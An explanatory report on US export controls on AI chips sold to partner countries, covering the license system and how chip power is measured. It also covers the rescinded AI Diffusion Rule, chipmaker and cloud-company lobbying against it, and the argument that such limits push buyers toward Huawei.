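# US chipmaker and cloud company lobbying against limits on AI chip sales to partner countries

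## How the United States limits AI chip sales, and who has a stake

American companies design most of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them. The controls began in October 2022, targeting China. In 2023 Washington extended them to some partner countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A partner country is one friendly to the United States, with or without a defense treaty. Since January 2025 Washington has proposed or imposed further limits on sales to partners. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has opposed many of those limits, mostly arguing that countries refused American chips will turn to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The big American cloud companies have also taken part in these disputes, not always on Nvidia's side. The position of these companies would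 also matter if Washington ever wanted to enforce limits on AI against data centers in an allied country, because they would own many of those data centers or supply the chips inside them.

An AI chip, for present purposes, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 or GB300.

### The license system

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which list sensitive goods by classification number. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside a foreign country. They also cover many chips that never enter the United States, because the "foreign direct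 product" rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that rule, the controls would miss most of the trade, since factories outside the United States, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of these chips.

A seller first has to work out whether a sale needs an export license, which is BIS's permission for a particular sale abroad. That depends on the chip, the destination, and who owns the buyer. If the sale needs a license, the seller applies through BIS's online system. For AI chips, the application must state the total computing power of all the chips in the shipment, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

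The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then reviews the application under one of three policies. Under a presumption of approval, it expects to grant the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied a presumption of denial to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most other destinations that needed a license got a presumption of approval, provided the buyer had no headquarters or parent company in an embargoed country.

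In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China. Sellers still needed a license. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a seller must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and its total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. Neither the new policy nor its conditions applied to sales to partner countries.

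Whether sales to a country need a license depends mostly on its country groups, which BIS lists by letter in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. A country can be in several groups at once, and China is in all three of the D groups below.

| Group | Reason for the group | Examples | License needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security | Vietnam, Kazakhstan | Yes |
| D:4 | Missile technology | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait | Yes |
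| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Yes, and also for companies based there that buy elsewhere |
| A:5 and A:6 | Closer export control partners | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom (A:5); Israel, Taiwan (A:6) | Generally no, even if the country is also in D:1 or D:4 |

Israel is an example of the last row. It is in D:4 but is exempt from the chip license requirement because it is also in A:6. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which both host American forces, are not in A:6, so they need licenses for the same chips that Israel can import without one. The country groups are decades older than the AI boom, and a missile technology listing now governs the sale of data center equipment.

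A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license wherever it takes delivery. BIS restated this in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had been getting high-end processors through their operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026).

Country groups also determine which license exceptions a seller can use. A license exception lets sellers who meet its terms make a whole class of sales without applying for a license. While the UAE was in D:4, for example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati trade show (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). In July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and put it in A:5, which made many more exceptions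 available.

For AI chips, though, BIS kept the UAE license requirement but waived it for named buyers. Emirati government agencies can now receive the chips without a license, as can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, have the same access until April 2027, unless BIS extends it. The listed American cloud companies can therefore get AI chips in the UAE more easily than most local firms can, but BIS can add or remove buyers from the list.

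### Measuring a chip's power

The regulations need a single number for how powerful a chip is. They use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip works on. Most chips can work at several bit lengths, and the regulations use whichever gives the highest result.

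The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, based on Nvidia's specifications. Halving that gives a MacTOPS of 494.75, so TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16, or about 15,832. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. This is more than three times the TPP of 4,800 at which the strictest controls generally begin.

The same arithmetic explains the January 2026 ceiling for China. The new review policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, and AMD's MI325X, the rival chip the policy was also meant to let through, has a TPP of roughly 20,900. The policy also caps memory bandwidth, because TPP measures only how fast a chip can calculate, not how fast data can reach it.

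TPP can also be added up across a shipment, a data center or a country, which makes it possible to set a cap, or ceiling, on how much computing power a country or company may import. BIS's November 2026 rule on Chinese customers' use of foreign data centers applies above 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, which would be a small part of a modern AI data center.

### Three kinds of limit

People arguing about "chip controls" often conflate policies with different purposes. The best known are limits on sales to countries of concern, above all China, to which US law restricts sensitive exports. These limits are meant to deny a rival computing power. Much of the best-documented lobbying by chipmakers is about these limits, and it is weak evidence of how the same companies would behave over sales to partner countries such as Japan or the UAE.

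Other limits restrict how much computing power partner countries can have. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have capped AI chip imports by many friendly countries, even if they obeyed every rule on China. Such limits are partly meant to address concerns about where the most powerful AI systems end up and who can control them.

Other limits treat partner countries as possible routes to China. They aim to prevent diversion, the movement of chips, or of access to them, from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if certain reports are filed. This kind of US-company exemption lets an American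 company import chips more easily than a local competitor.

Diversion can happen without smuggling when a Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data center over a network, which is called remote access. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power this way fell outside the export regulations, and repeated the view in 2014. So until November 2026, the controls did not stop a data center from renting chips to a customer that could not have bought them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

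A single measure can serve two of these purposes. A license requirement for chip sales to Malaysia, meant to stop smuggling, also gives the US government a say in how much computing power Malaysia builds. Companies and governments may disagree about which purpose is the real one.

### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center products brought in $107.6 billion of that. Net income was $65.3 billion.

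*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's securities filing, splits the revenue by type of customer. Hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, accounted for $60.1 billion. Another $47.5 billion came from a category that Nvidia calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. This category includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Everything outside data centers came to $8.2 billion.

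Nvidia's sales in the AI clouds, industrial and enterprise category rose 195% in a year, while its hyperscale sales rose about 70%, judging from the growth figures. Its sales are therefore growing faster among customers outside the biggest cloud companies. A cap on foreign buyers or a license requirement for foreign neoclouds would mainly affect that part of the business.

In the filing, Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data center computing products in China. Its lobbying over China is thus an attempt to win back a market, while its lobbying over partner countries protects sales it already makes or expects to make. The breakdown of sales by customer doesn't show how large its sales in partner countries are, because Microsoft or Oracle can install the chips it buys in Virginia or in Abu Dhabi.

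The cloud companies' sums are even larger. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, puts capital spending by five major technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. It is expected to rise a further 75% in 2026, which would bring the total to over $700 billion. This spending covers chips and the servers, networking and cooling around them.

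Chipmakers want as many buyers as they can get. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, so it gives up a lot of profit when it loses a sale. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, and it will need customers for what it has promised to buy. It also has reason not to rely too heavily on the hyperscalers, because some of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips. Selling to Gulf governments or Southeast Asian neoclouds makes Nvidia less dependent on them.

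ABC News reports that manufacturing capacity and memory supplies have struggled to keep up with demand. In a shortage, Nvidia can usually sell the chips barred from one country to customers elsewhere, so the limit costs the company little that quarter. The limit would cost it more later if supply catches up or if the excluded country has built its data centers around another company's chips. Nvidia's current revenue is therefore a poor measure of what the company thinks a limit on partner countries would cost.

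The shortage affects a hyperscaler differently because it buys chips and has to wait while they go to other buyers. It wants a secure supply and the freedom to build data centers abroad, where its customers are and where land and power may be easier to find. It can accept strict limits on other buyers, and may even benefit from them, if it is exempt.

The companies' interests therefore differ across the three kinds of limit. Limits on sales to China mostly hurt chipmakers and might free up supply for American cloud companies. Caps on partner countries' computing power hurt Nvidia's sales to foreign buyers. They can also delay a hyperscaler's construction and equipping of large data centers, unless the rule accommodates American companies. Which companies are hurt by limits against diversion depends on how the rule is written. In the five countries named in November 2026, the American company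 CoreWeave could import chips without a license, while Nebius, headquartered in Amsterdam, would need one. The controls on remote access could hurt any cloud company that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese customers abroad.

### Where a company can apply pressure

The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual notice and public comment requirements, so BIS can put a rule into force without first proposing it. Companies therefore have to make their case privately beforehand or ask for changes afterward. A license decision concerns one seller's deal, and the law generally keeps the details confidential. Passing a statute is slower and more public because it needs votes in Congress, and opponents have many chances to stop it. Once it passes, though, BIS cannot reverse it on its own, as it can a rule.

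Officials outside the Commerce Department may also influence these rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS's press release for the November rule, states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Comments filed after a rule is issued can have some effect. BIS received 43 relevant comments on its October 2022 controls, which were aimed at China. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. In its 2023 revision, BIS replied that it shared the concern that unilateral controls could put American companies at a disadvantage, and it narrowed one broad category of controlled goods. The revision also extended the chip controls from China to countries in groups D:1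 and D:4, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE.

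## The AI Diffusion Rule's caps on partner countries and the campaign against them

At the start of January 2025, American companies could ship any number of AI chips to Poland, Switzerland or Israel without a license. On January 13, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have ended this. It required a license to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased the requirement for certain countries and buyers. The rule took legal effect immediately, but companies had until May 15 to comply, and BIS abandoned it on May 13.

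The rule also covered model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, though the companies fought mainly over the chips. It would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

### Who could buy, and how much

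BIS (2025) exempted 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could use a license exception after signing a certificate about how they would use the chips. Eligibility depended on both the destination and the buyer's home country, so a Polish company could not use the exception for a data center in Germany.

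BIS kept its presumption of denial for the most restricted destinations, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Every other country fell into a capped middle group, which included NATO members such as Poland, Greece and Portugal, along with Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Mexico, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. BIS would approve licenses for each country until the chips licensed since the start of 2025 totaled 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further licenses through 2027. An H100 calculates as fast as an H200, so its TPP is also about 15,832, which makes the cap equivalent to roughly 49,900 H100s. This matches the 50,000 chips per country given in the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement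 with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

Some chips did not count toward the cap. Any buyer outside the barred group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Companies that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users", meaning BIS would approve the company and its data centers in advance instead of reviewing each sale. A company from the United States or one of the 18 could seek universal status, which let it build in many countries under a single approval. A company from anywhere outside the barred group could seek national status, which covered one country at a time.

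| Route into a capped country | Limit | In H100s | Counts toward the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Individual license | 790 million TPP for the whole country through 2027 | About 50,000 | Yes |
| National status | 633 million TPP per company at first, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
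| Universal status | 7% of the company's own AI computing power | Depends on the company | No |

A company with universal status could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in the capped countries combined. An American company with that status also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

Pre-approved companies had a long list of duties, including meeting US government cybersecurity standards with a yearly outside audit, keeping windows out of server rooms, and reporting twice a year on where their chips were. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, so a foreign data center operator that wanted this status would have had to choose between American chips and Huawei's.

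### A Polish order for 20,000 chips

Suppose a Polish cloud company wanted to buy 20,000 H100s in early 2025. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the order would total about 317 million TPP, nearly 12 times the small-order limit, so the supplier would need a license. BIS would expect to grant it, but the purchase would use up 40% of Poland's three-year cap. A second order of the same size would leave room for only about 9,900 more chips for all other buyers that needed a license, including hospitals, universities and government agencies.

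The Polish company could instead apply for national status. Its 20,000 chips would fit within the first allocation of about 40,000 and would not count against the national cap. But it would first have to pass the security vetting, and the rule's guidelines tied national status to an arrangement between the buyer's government and the US government, which the company could do little to speed up.

Now suppose the same company rents the computing power from an American hyperscaler that has universal status and owns the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide. The hyperscaler could install up to 7% of its total, or 70,000, in Poland, so 20,000 would be well within its limit. It would not need a license, and the chips would not count against Poland's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms this way of counting. The hyperscaler would have to notify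 BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a data center in a new location.

For an order of this size, the rule clearly favored the hyperscaler. A single American company could bring more chips into Poland than all the buyers without pre-approval combined. The advantage grew with the size of the company's fleet. A firm with only 200,000 H100s could place no more than 14,000 in Poland, too few for this customer. For an order of 1,500 chips, the route would have made little difference because the small-order exception covered it.

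The Polish customer would rent chips rather than own them, and the hyperscaler would need BIS's permission before letting it train one of the largest closed models on them. BIS did not restrict ordinary use of finished AI models.

The rule left the hyperscaler better off than its foreign rivals but worse off than it had been a month earlier, when it could send chips to Poland without needing a special status, staying under a percentage limit or undergoing an audit. This helps to explain why large American cloud companies fought a rule that gave them the best terms of any foreign investor in the capped countries.

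### Why the government wanted caps

The Biden administration gave security reasons for the rule first. BIS cited intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced AI could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The administration also argued that controls on China alone could not stop chips from being diverted there through other countries, and that a worldwide license requirement would give BIS a record of large shipments.

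Officials also cared about where the computing power would be. The White House wrote that the United States should not "offshore" AI, and that the limits on universal status would keep "frontier training at home" (frontier training means training the most capable new models). An American company could install 7% of its chips in a trusted country but not 10%, a limit that makes sense only as a way to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and its closest allies. The risk of diversion to China explains the vetting and the audits, but not that limit.

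The caps also gave Washington bargaining power, because a capped government that wanted more chips had to align its export controls with American ones.

The fact sheet presented the small-order exception as an improvement because the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the threshold and would move faster. That was true for countries that already needed licenses, such as Saudi Arabia, but buyers in Poland or Israel, which had not needed them, gained nothing. The share of orders below the threshold is also a poor measure of the share of chips, because most chips go to a few very large customers.

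### The objections, and how well they hold up

Oracle attacked the rule before its publication. On December 19, 2024, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, criticized a draft in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). He called it the worst technology idea the government had ever had and predicted that it would hand most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. Nvidia and Microsoft later issued their own statements.

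Nvidia made the most sweeping objection. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote in a company post that the rule was an "anti-China" measure in name only and would do nothing for American security. He also objected that it controlled technology already found in gaming PCs. But the rule let sellers use a license exception to ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers to any country outside the barred group, even if the chips were powerful enough to fall under the controls. A gamer in Warsaw, for example, could still have bought a graphics card. Finkle's wider claim, that the rule would do nothing for security, depends on whether one counts the location of computing power as a security matter, and he did not address the government's argument about that.

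The companies also complained about secrecy. Finkle wrote that officials had drafted the rule in secret. Glueck (2025) complained in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* of no consultation on the first regulation of nearly all commercial cloud computing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, objected that the administration was rushing out a major change just before a presidential transition, without meaningful input from industry. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, countered that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months and had considered the private sector's views each time, Export Compliance Daily reported. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pointed to the 120 days for public comment and said that the next administration might well make changes as a result.

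Both accounts can be true, because officials may have listened to companies for months without showing them the text. Oracle was working from a leaked draft. BIS changed that draft before publication, giving companies 120 days to comply instead of 60 but cutting the number of exempt countries from 20 to 18.

In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) identified the two countries that dropped out as Poland and Switzerland, and asked what these friendly countries had done in the meantime. He also pointed out that Israel was now in the same group as Yemen, though in practice Israel would have had better prospects because its companies were more likely to pass the vetting for national status and its government was more likely to get a doubled cap. But the objection about Poland is hard to answer. The White House said only that the exempt partners had strong protections for technology and interests aligned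 with those of the United States, which does not explain why Spain met the test and Poland did not.

Capped governments made the same complaint. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement that the rule treated some EU members differently from others, and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went to Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centers there, and wrote afterward that Polish leaders were asking why Washington had put them in a second tier. His February 27 post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), argued that second-tier status did harm even before a country reached its cap, because customers deciding where to build their businesses wanted to know that they could get more computing power in later years.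 The government's best reply was the national status route, which would have let a single company reach 320,000 chips in 2027. But BIS had set no allocations for later years, when the data centers would still be in use.

Oracle made the most detailed case against the percentages. Glueck divided 25% by 7% and concluded that a hyperscaler could serve only about three and a half of the 143 countries in the middle group, leaving most of them with nothing. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that the company puts the maximum in each country it chooses. It could instead put 1% in each of 25 countries. Countries that the hyperscalers passed over would not have been left without chips either, since local buyers could still use licenses, national status and the small-order exception. Glueck also warned that even some of the 18 might get none, but a company in Germany, one of the 18,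 could buy as many chips as it liked directly from Nvidia.

He made a better point about the percentages, which let a company send more chips to India if it installed more in Virginia for gaming or office software. The danger of a given number of chips in India doesn't depend on what the company does at home. This is a correct criticism of a rule against diversion. It has less force against a rule meant to keep foreign computing power from growing faster than American computing power, because a ratio is the natural way to write such a rule.

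It is also unclear how much the limits would have restricted the largest companies. Smith wrote that Microsoft would spend more than half of its planned $80 billion for AI infrastructure that year in the United States, and that most of its computing power would stay there. Microsoft was already planning to do roughly what the 50% limit required. The 7% limit was more likely to cause trouble if a company wanted to build a single very large site in one country.

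Oracle also objected to the cost of the security standards. The rule drew on FedRAMP High, the US government's requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. According to Glueck, no data center abroad could meet these requirements, because one of them is a location under US jurisdiction. BIS probably did not intend to enforce that requirement literally, since it wrote the standards for data centers worldwide and the rule called for security "consistent with" FedRAMP High. Compliance would still have been expensive, because thousands of existing data centers had never had a reason to meet such standards, and companies that wanted universal status would have had to meet them even in exempt countries.

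All three companies argued that customers who could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones. Smith called the rule a gift to China's AI sector. Glueck claimed that the draft would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, but his post includes no calculation for that figure. The figure is hard to reconcile with the rule, which left the United States and 18 rich economies uncapped. Whether Chinese suppliers could have served the remaining countries depends on how many chips Huawei could make.

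### Who wanted the caps

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was the most prominent corporate supporter of the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, urged the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the small-order threshold, about $40 million in chips, because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below it. It also proposed letting capped countries with good security obtain more chips through agreements with Washington, and asked for more enforcement funding. Above all, it opposed any pause, arguing that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

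Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, does not sell chips. It buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Anthropic argued in its comment that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build on a large scale both in the United States and abroad. If so, a cap on foreign data centers would have left more for domestic buyers of computing power, including Anthropic. Anthropic therefore stood to gain from the caps, while Nvidia stood to lose, though this doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong.

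The evidence on smuggling in Anthropic's comment was uneven. The comment mentioned processors hidden in a fake pregnancy belly, but the news story it cited was about Intel desktop processors, which are not used to train large AI models. Another example involved 53,000 chips sent to China through a South Korean company for $12 million, or about $226 each, while the comment's own figures imply a price of more than $23,000 for an H100. A Singapore case was much more relevant because it concerned diversion through a capped partner country, which the rule was partly meant to prevent. Prosecutors there alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, and Anthropic linked the case to Nvidia chips for DeepSeek.

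Nvidia responded to Anthropic's weakest example, accusing the company of telling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, Fortune). PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions* also quotes Nvidia as saying that America "cannot manipulate regulators" to win in AI. The exchange was mostly about China's access to chips, although Anthropic had filed its comment on a rule that mainly limited partner countries.

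Both sides used DeepSeek to support their case. Glueck took the strong model the company released in January 2025 as a sign that Chinese firms could manage with weaker chips, so customers turned away by American suppliers would have an alternative. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had said the embargo on advanced chips was the company's main constraint. His statement is evidence that controls on China had some effect, but it is little help in deciding whether to cap chip sales to partner countries such as Poland.

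Others supported parts of the rule. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended combining protective measures with a greater effort to promote American AI abroad (CNAS 2025). While the administration was preparing a replacement, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked it to keep the incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier training capacity in the United States, along with strict security for data centers overseas. Their request shows that members of both parties, not only Biden's officials, were concerned about moving AI abroad.

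### What each company wanted instead

The companies agreed that the caps should go but wanted different things in their place. In his statement, Finkle proposed no alternative beyond a return to the policies of the first Trump administration. Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the whole rule and start again with a proposal that companies could comment on before it became binding. Glueck accepted strict controls on China and wanted any new rule to target specific dangerous uses and very large data centers.

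Microsoft asked for less, with Smith urging BIS to remove the caps and stop treating friendly countries as a second tier, but to keep the security standards, the limits on use and the vetting of data center operators. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to carry out the rule. Such a rule would have suited Microsoft, which could afford the audits more easily than a new cloud company in Warsaw or Jakarta. It would also have done more to stop diversion than Nvidia's or Oracle's proposals.

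None of these companies defended a cap on partner countries, not even the two hyperscalers that the rule treated best. Some of the rule's proponents in government had apparently claimed to be protecting American cloud companies from foreign competition. Glueck answered that the industry did not need the help.

### Why BIS dropped the rule

In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They warned of stalled investments, lost partnerships, and China capturing the world market (Office of Senator Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*). On April 30, a group of House members also wrote to Lutnick, asking him to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change it (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). By May 7, the administration's plan to rescind the rule was public, and Senator Ricketts's office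 welcomed it in a statement (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025).

BIS made the decision official on May 13. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The main reasons BIS gave in its announcement were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

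The first reason was the industry's argument, and the second was the capped governments' complaint, which Microsoft had also relayed. The companies' case had clearly reached the administration, or at least matched what it already believed, but that is far from enough to show that lobbying caused the decision.

The formal comments cannot have determined the decision to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2025) recorded 67 of them, but the comment period ran until May 15, and the plan to rescind the rule was already public on May 7. If companies influenced the decision, they did so through private contact, published statements or members of Congress.

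The change of president mattered more than any single company's effort. Oracle was already campaigning in December 2024, and Nvidia objected on the day the rule came out, yet the Biden administration went ahead. Much the same objections succeeded four months later under President Trump. The companies evidently saw the new administration as an opportunity. Finkle praised the first Trump administration a week before the second began, and Smith opened his post by agreeing with a speech by Vice President JD Vance.

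But the change of president did not make complete withdrawal inevitable, because the administration could have amended the rule. Two weeks after the rule came out, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that the concerns behind it would continue to motivate Trump's officials, and advised companies to prepare to comply. The administration left the rule in place for almost four months, and in early May the press was still reporting that Trump was revising it. Microsoft had publicly described one way to amend the rule, but the administration scrapped it, as Oracle had asked. Lobbying may have had its greatest influence on the choice between repairing the rule and scrapping it, though no published document shows that any company's lobbying was decisive.

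Foreign governments also had influence. BIS cited diplomatic damage as a reason for rescinding the rule, and on the day of the announcement Trump was in Saudi Arabia, one of the capped countries, starting a Gulf tour that produced large chip deals. Nvidia and the Gulf governments wanted the same result, so it is unclear from the timing which had more influence.

The administration's China policy that spring suggests it was not simply doing what Nvidia wanted. In April it had restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers, even though those customers had reportedly placed $16 billion in orders. Nvidia lost that dispute, but within about a month it won the one over partner countries, in which it had the support of foreign governments, other American companies and Republican senators.

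## The argument that limits on partners hand markets to Huawei

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule's caps would send customers to Chinese suppliers. This is called backfill, where a foreign rival supplies the goods that American companies may not sell. For AI chips the rival is usually Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. After the rule ended, critics of the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority, made the same prediction.

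The strongest version of the argument is that losing one order can have lasting effects. A government or telecoms company that builds its first AI data center chooses a supplier, trains its engineers on that supplier's software, and usually returns to the same supplier when it needs more chips. If American companies can't sell to it, Huawei gets the order and probably the next one too. The US government then has little say in how the data center operates, and Huawei gains money and customers that help it improve its chips.

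Nvidia worried in May 2025 that limits on sales to other countries would let Chinese AI platforms take the place of American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*. Trump administration officials share this worry and want the world to use American AI hardware so that China doesn't dominate data centers as it did telecoms, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*. A State Department spokesperson, without naming Huawei, told Bloomberg that authoritarian governments can manipulate or disrupt "untrusted suppliers".

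The argument has five premises:

1. A partner country that can't get American chips will buy elsewhere.
2. Huawei can supply good enough chips in large enough numbers.
3. Huawei would export those chips instead of selling them to Chinese customers.
4. Customers who switch to Huawei will stay, because software and skills tie them to it.
5. The lost sales harm American research or security more than the limit protects them.

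### Whether a refused buyer would turn to Huawei

A buyer that can't get Nvidia chips can wait, build a smaller data center, or rent computing power from an American cloud company instead of buying from Huawei. Washington has also tried to use the law to stop buyers from choosing Huawei.

On May 13, 2025, the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS published *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. General Prohibition 10, an older part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service a controlled item if they know that someone has broken the regulations, or is about to, in connection with it.

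BIS applied this to Chinese chips by reasoning that a powerful Chinese AI chip probably falls under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule. The designer would then have needed a US license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS presumes that nobody obtained these licenses, so the chip was probably made in violation of US export controls. Anyone who uses it after reading the guidance will find it hard to claim they didn't know this.

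The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it also covers other Chinese chips above the control threshold, a TPP of 4,800. These probably include the newer Ascend 950, which performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 8,000. The penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. BIS exempts only buyers who want a chip purely for technical analysis.

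The document warns that using these chips "risks violating" US controls. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported that BIS's announcement went further, calling the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" a violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, advised clients that the guidance effectively prohibits foreigners as well as Americans from using the chips, and that no license exceptions for advanced chips apply.

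Fortune (2025) suggested that Washington might be setting up a choice between Nvidia and Huawei. The guidance makes Huawei a risky second supplier for a company that wants to keep buying American technology. But the threat of losing American chips does little to deter a buyer that can't get them anyway. A cap that allows some purchases therefore keeps most of the deterrent, while a complete ban would weaken it.

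Malaysia has come closest to testing the guidance. In May 2025, days after BIS issued it, the deputy communications minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office quickly retracted the remarks, and the investment ministry called the project private. Bloomberg reported that some Trump officials took this as evidence that the guidance was an effective deterrent.

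In September 2026, however, Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian government was leaning toward Huawei's 910C for an AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). The government had not signed a deal, which Bloomberg said would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Stan (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no government had yet openly refused to follow the guidance.

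This shows that a partner might buy from Huawei, but it is weak evidence that American limits would be the reason. Washington did not require licenses for chips sold to Malaysia until November, and Telekom Malaysia, the state-linked company chosen to run the project, already used Nvidia chips for its AI service. Malaysia also had reasons to choose Huawei that buying more Nvidia chips would not remove. The government wanted sensitive data to stay in the country, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had criticized the US Cloud Act, which lets American courts compel US technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. Telekom Malaysia also already had a partnership with Huawei.

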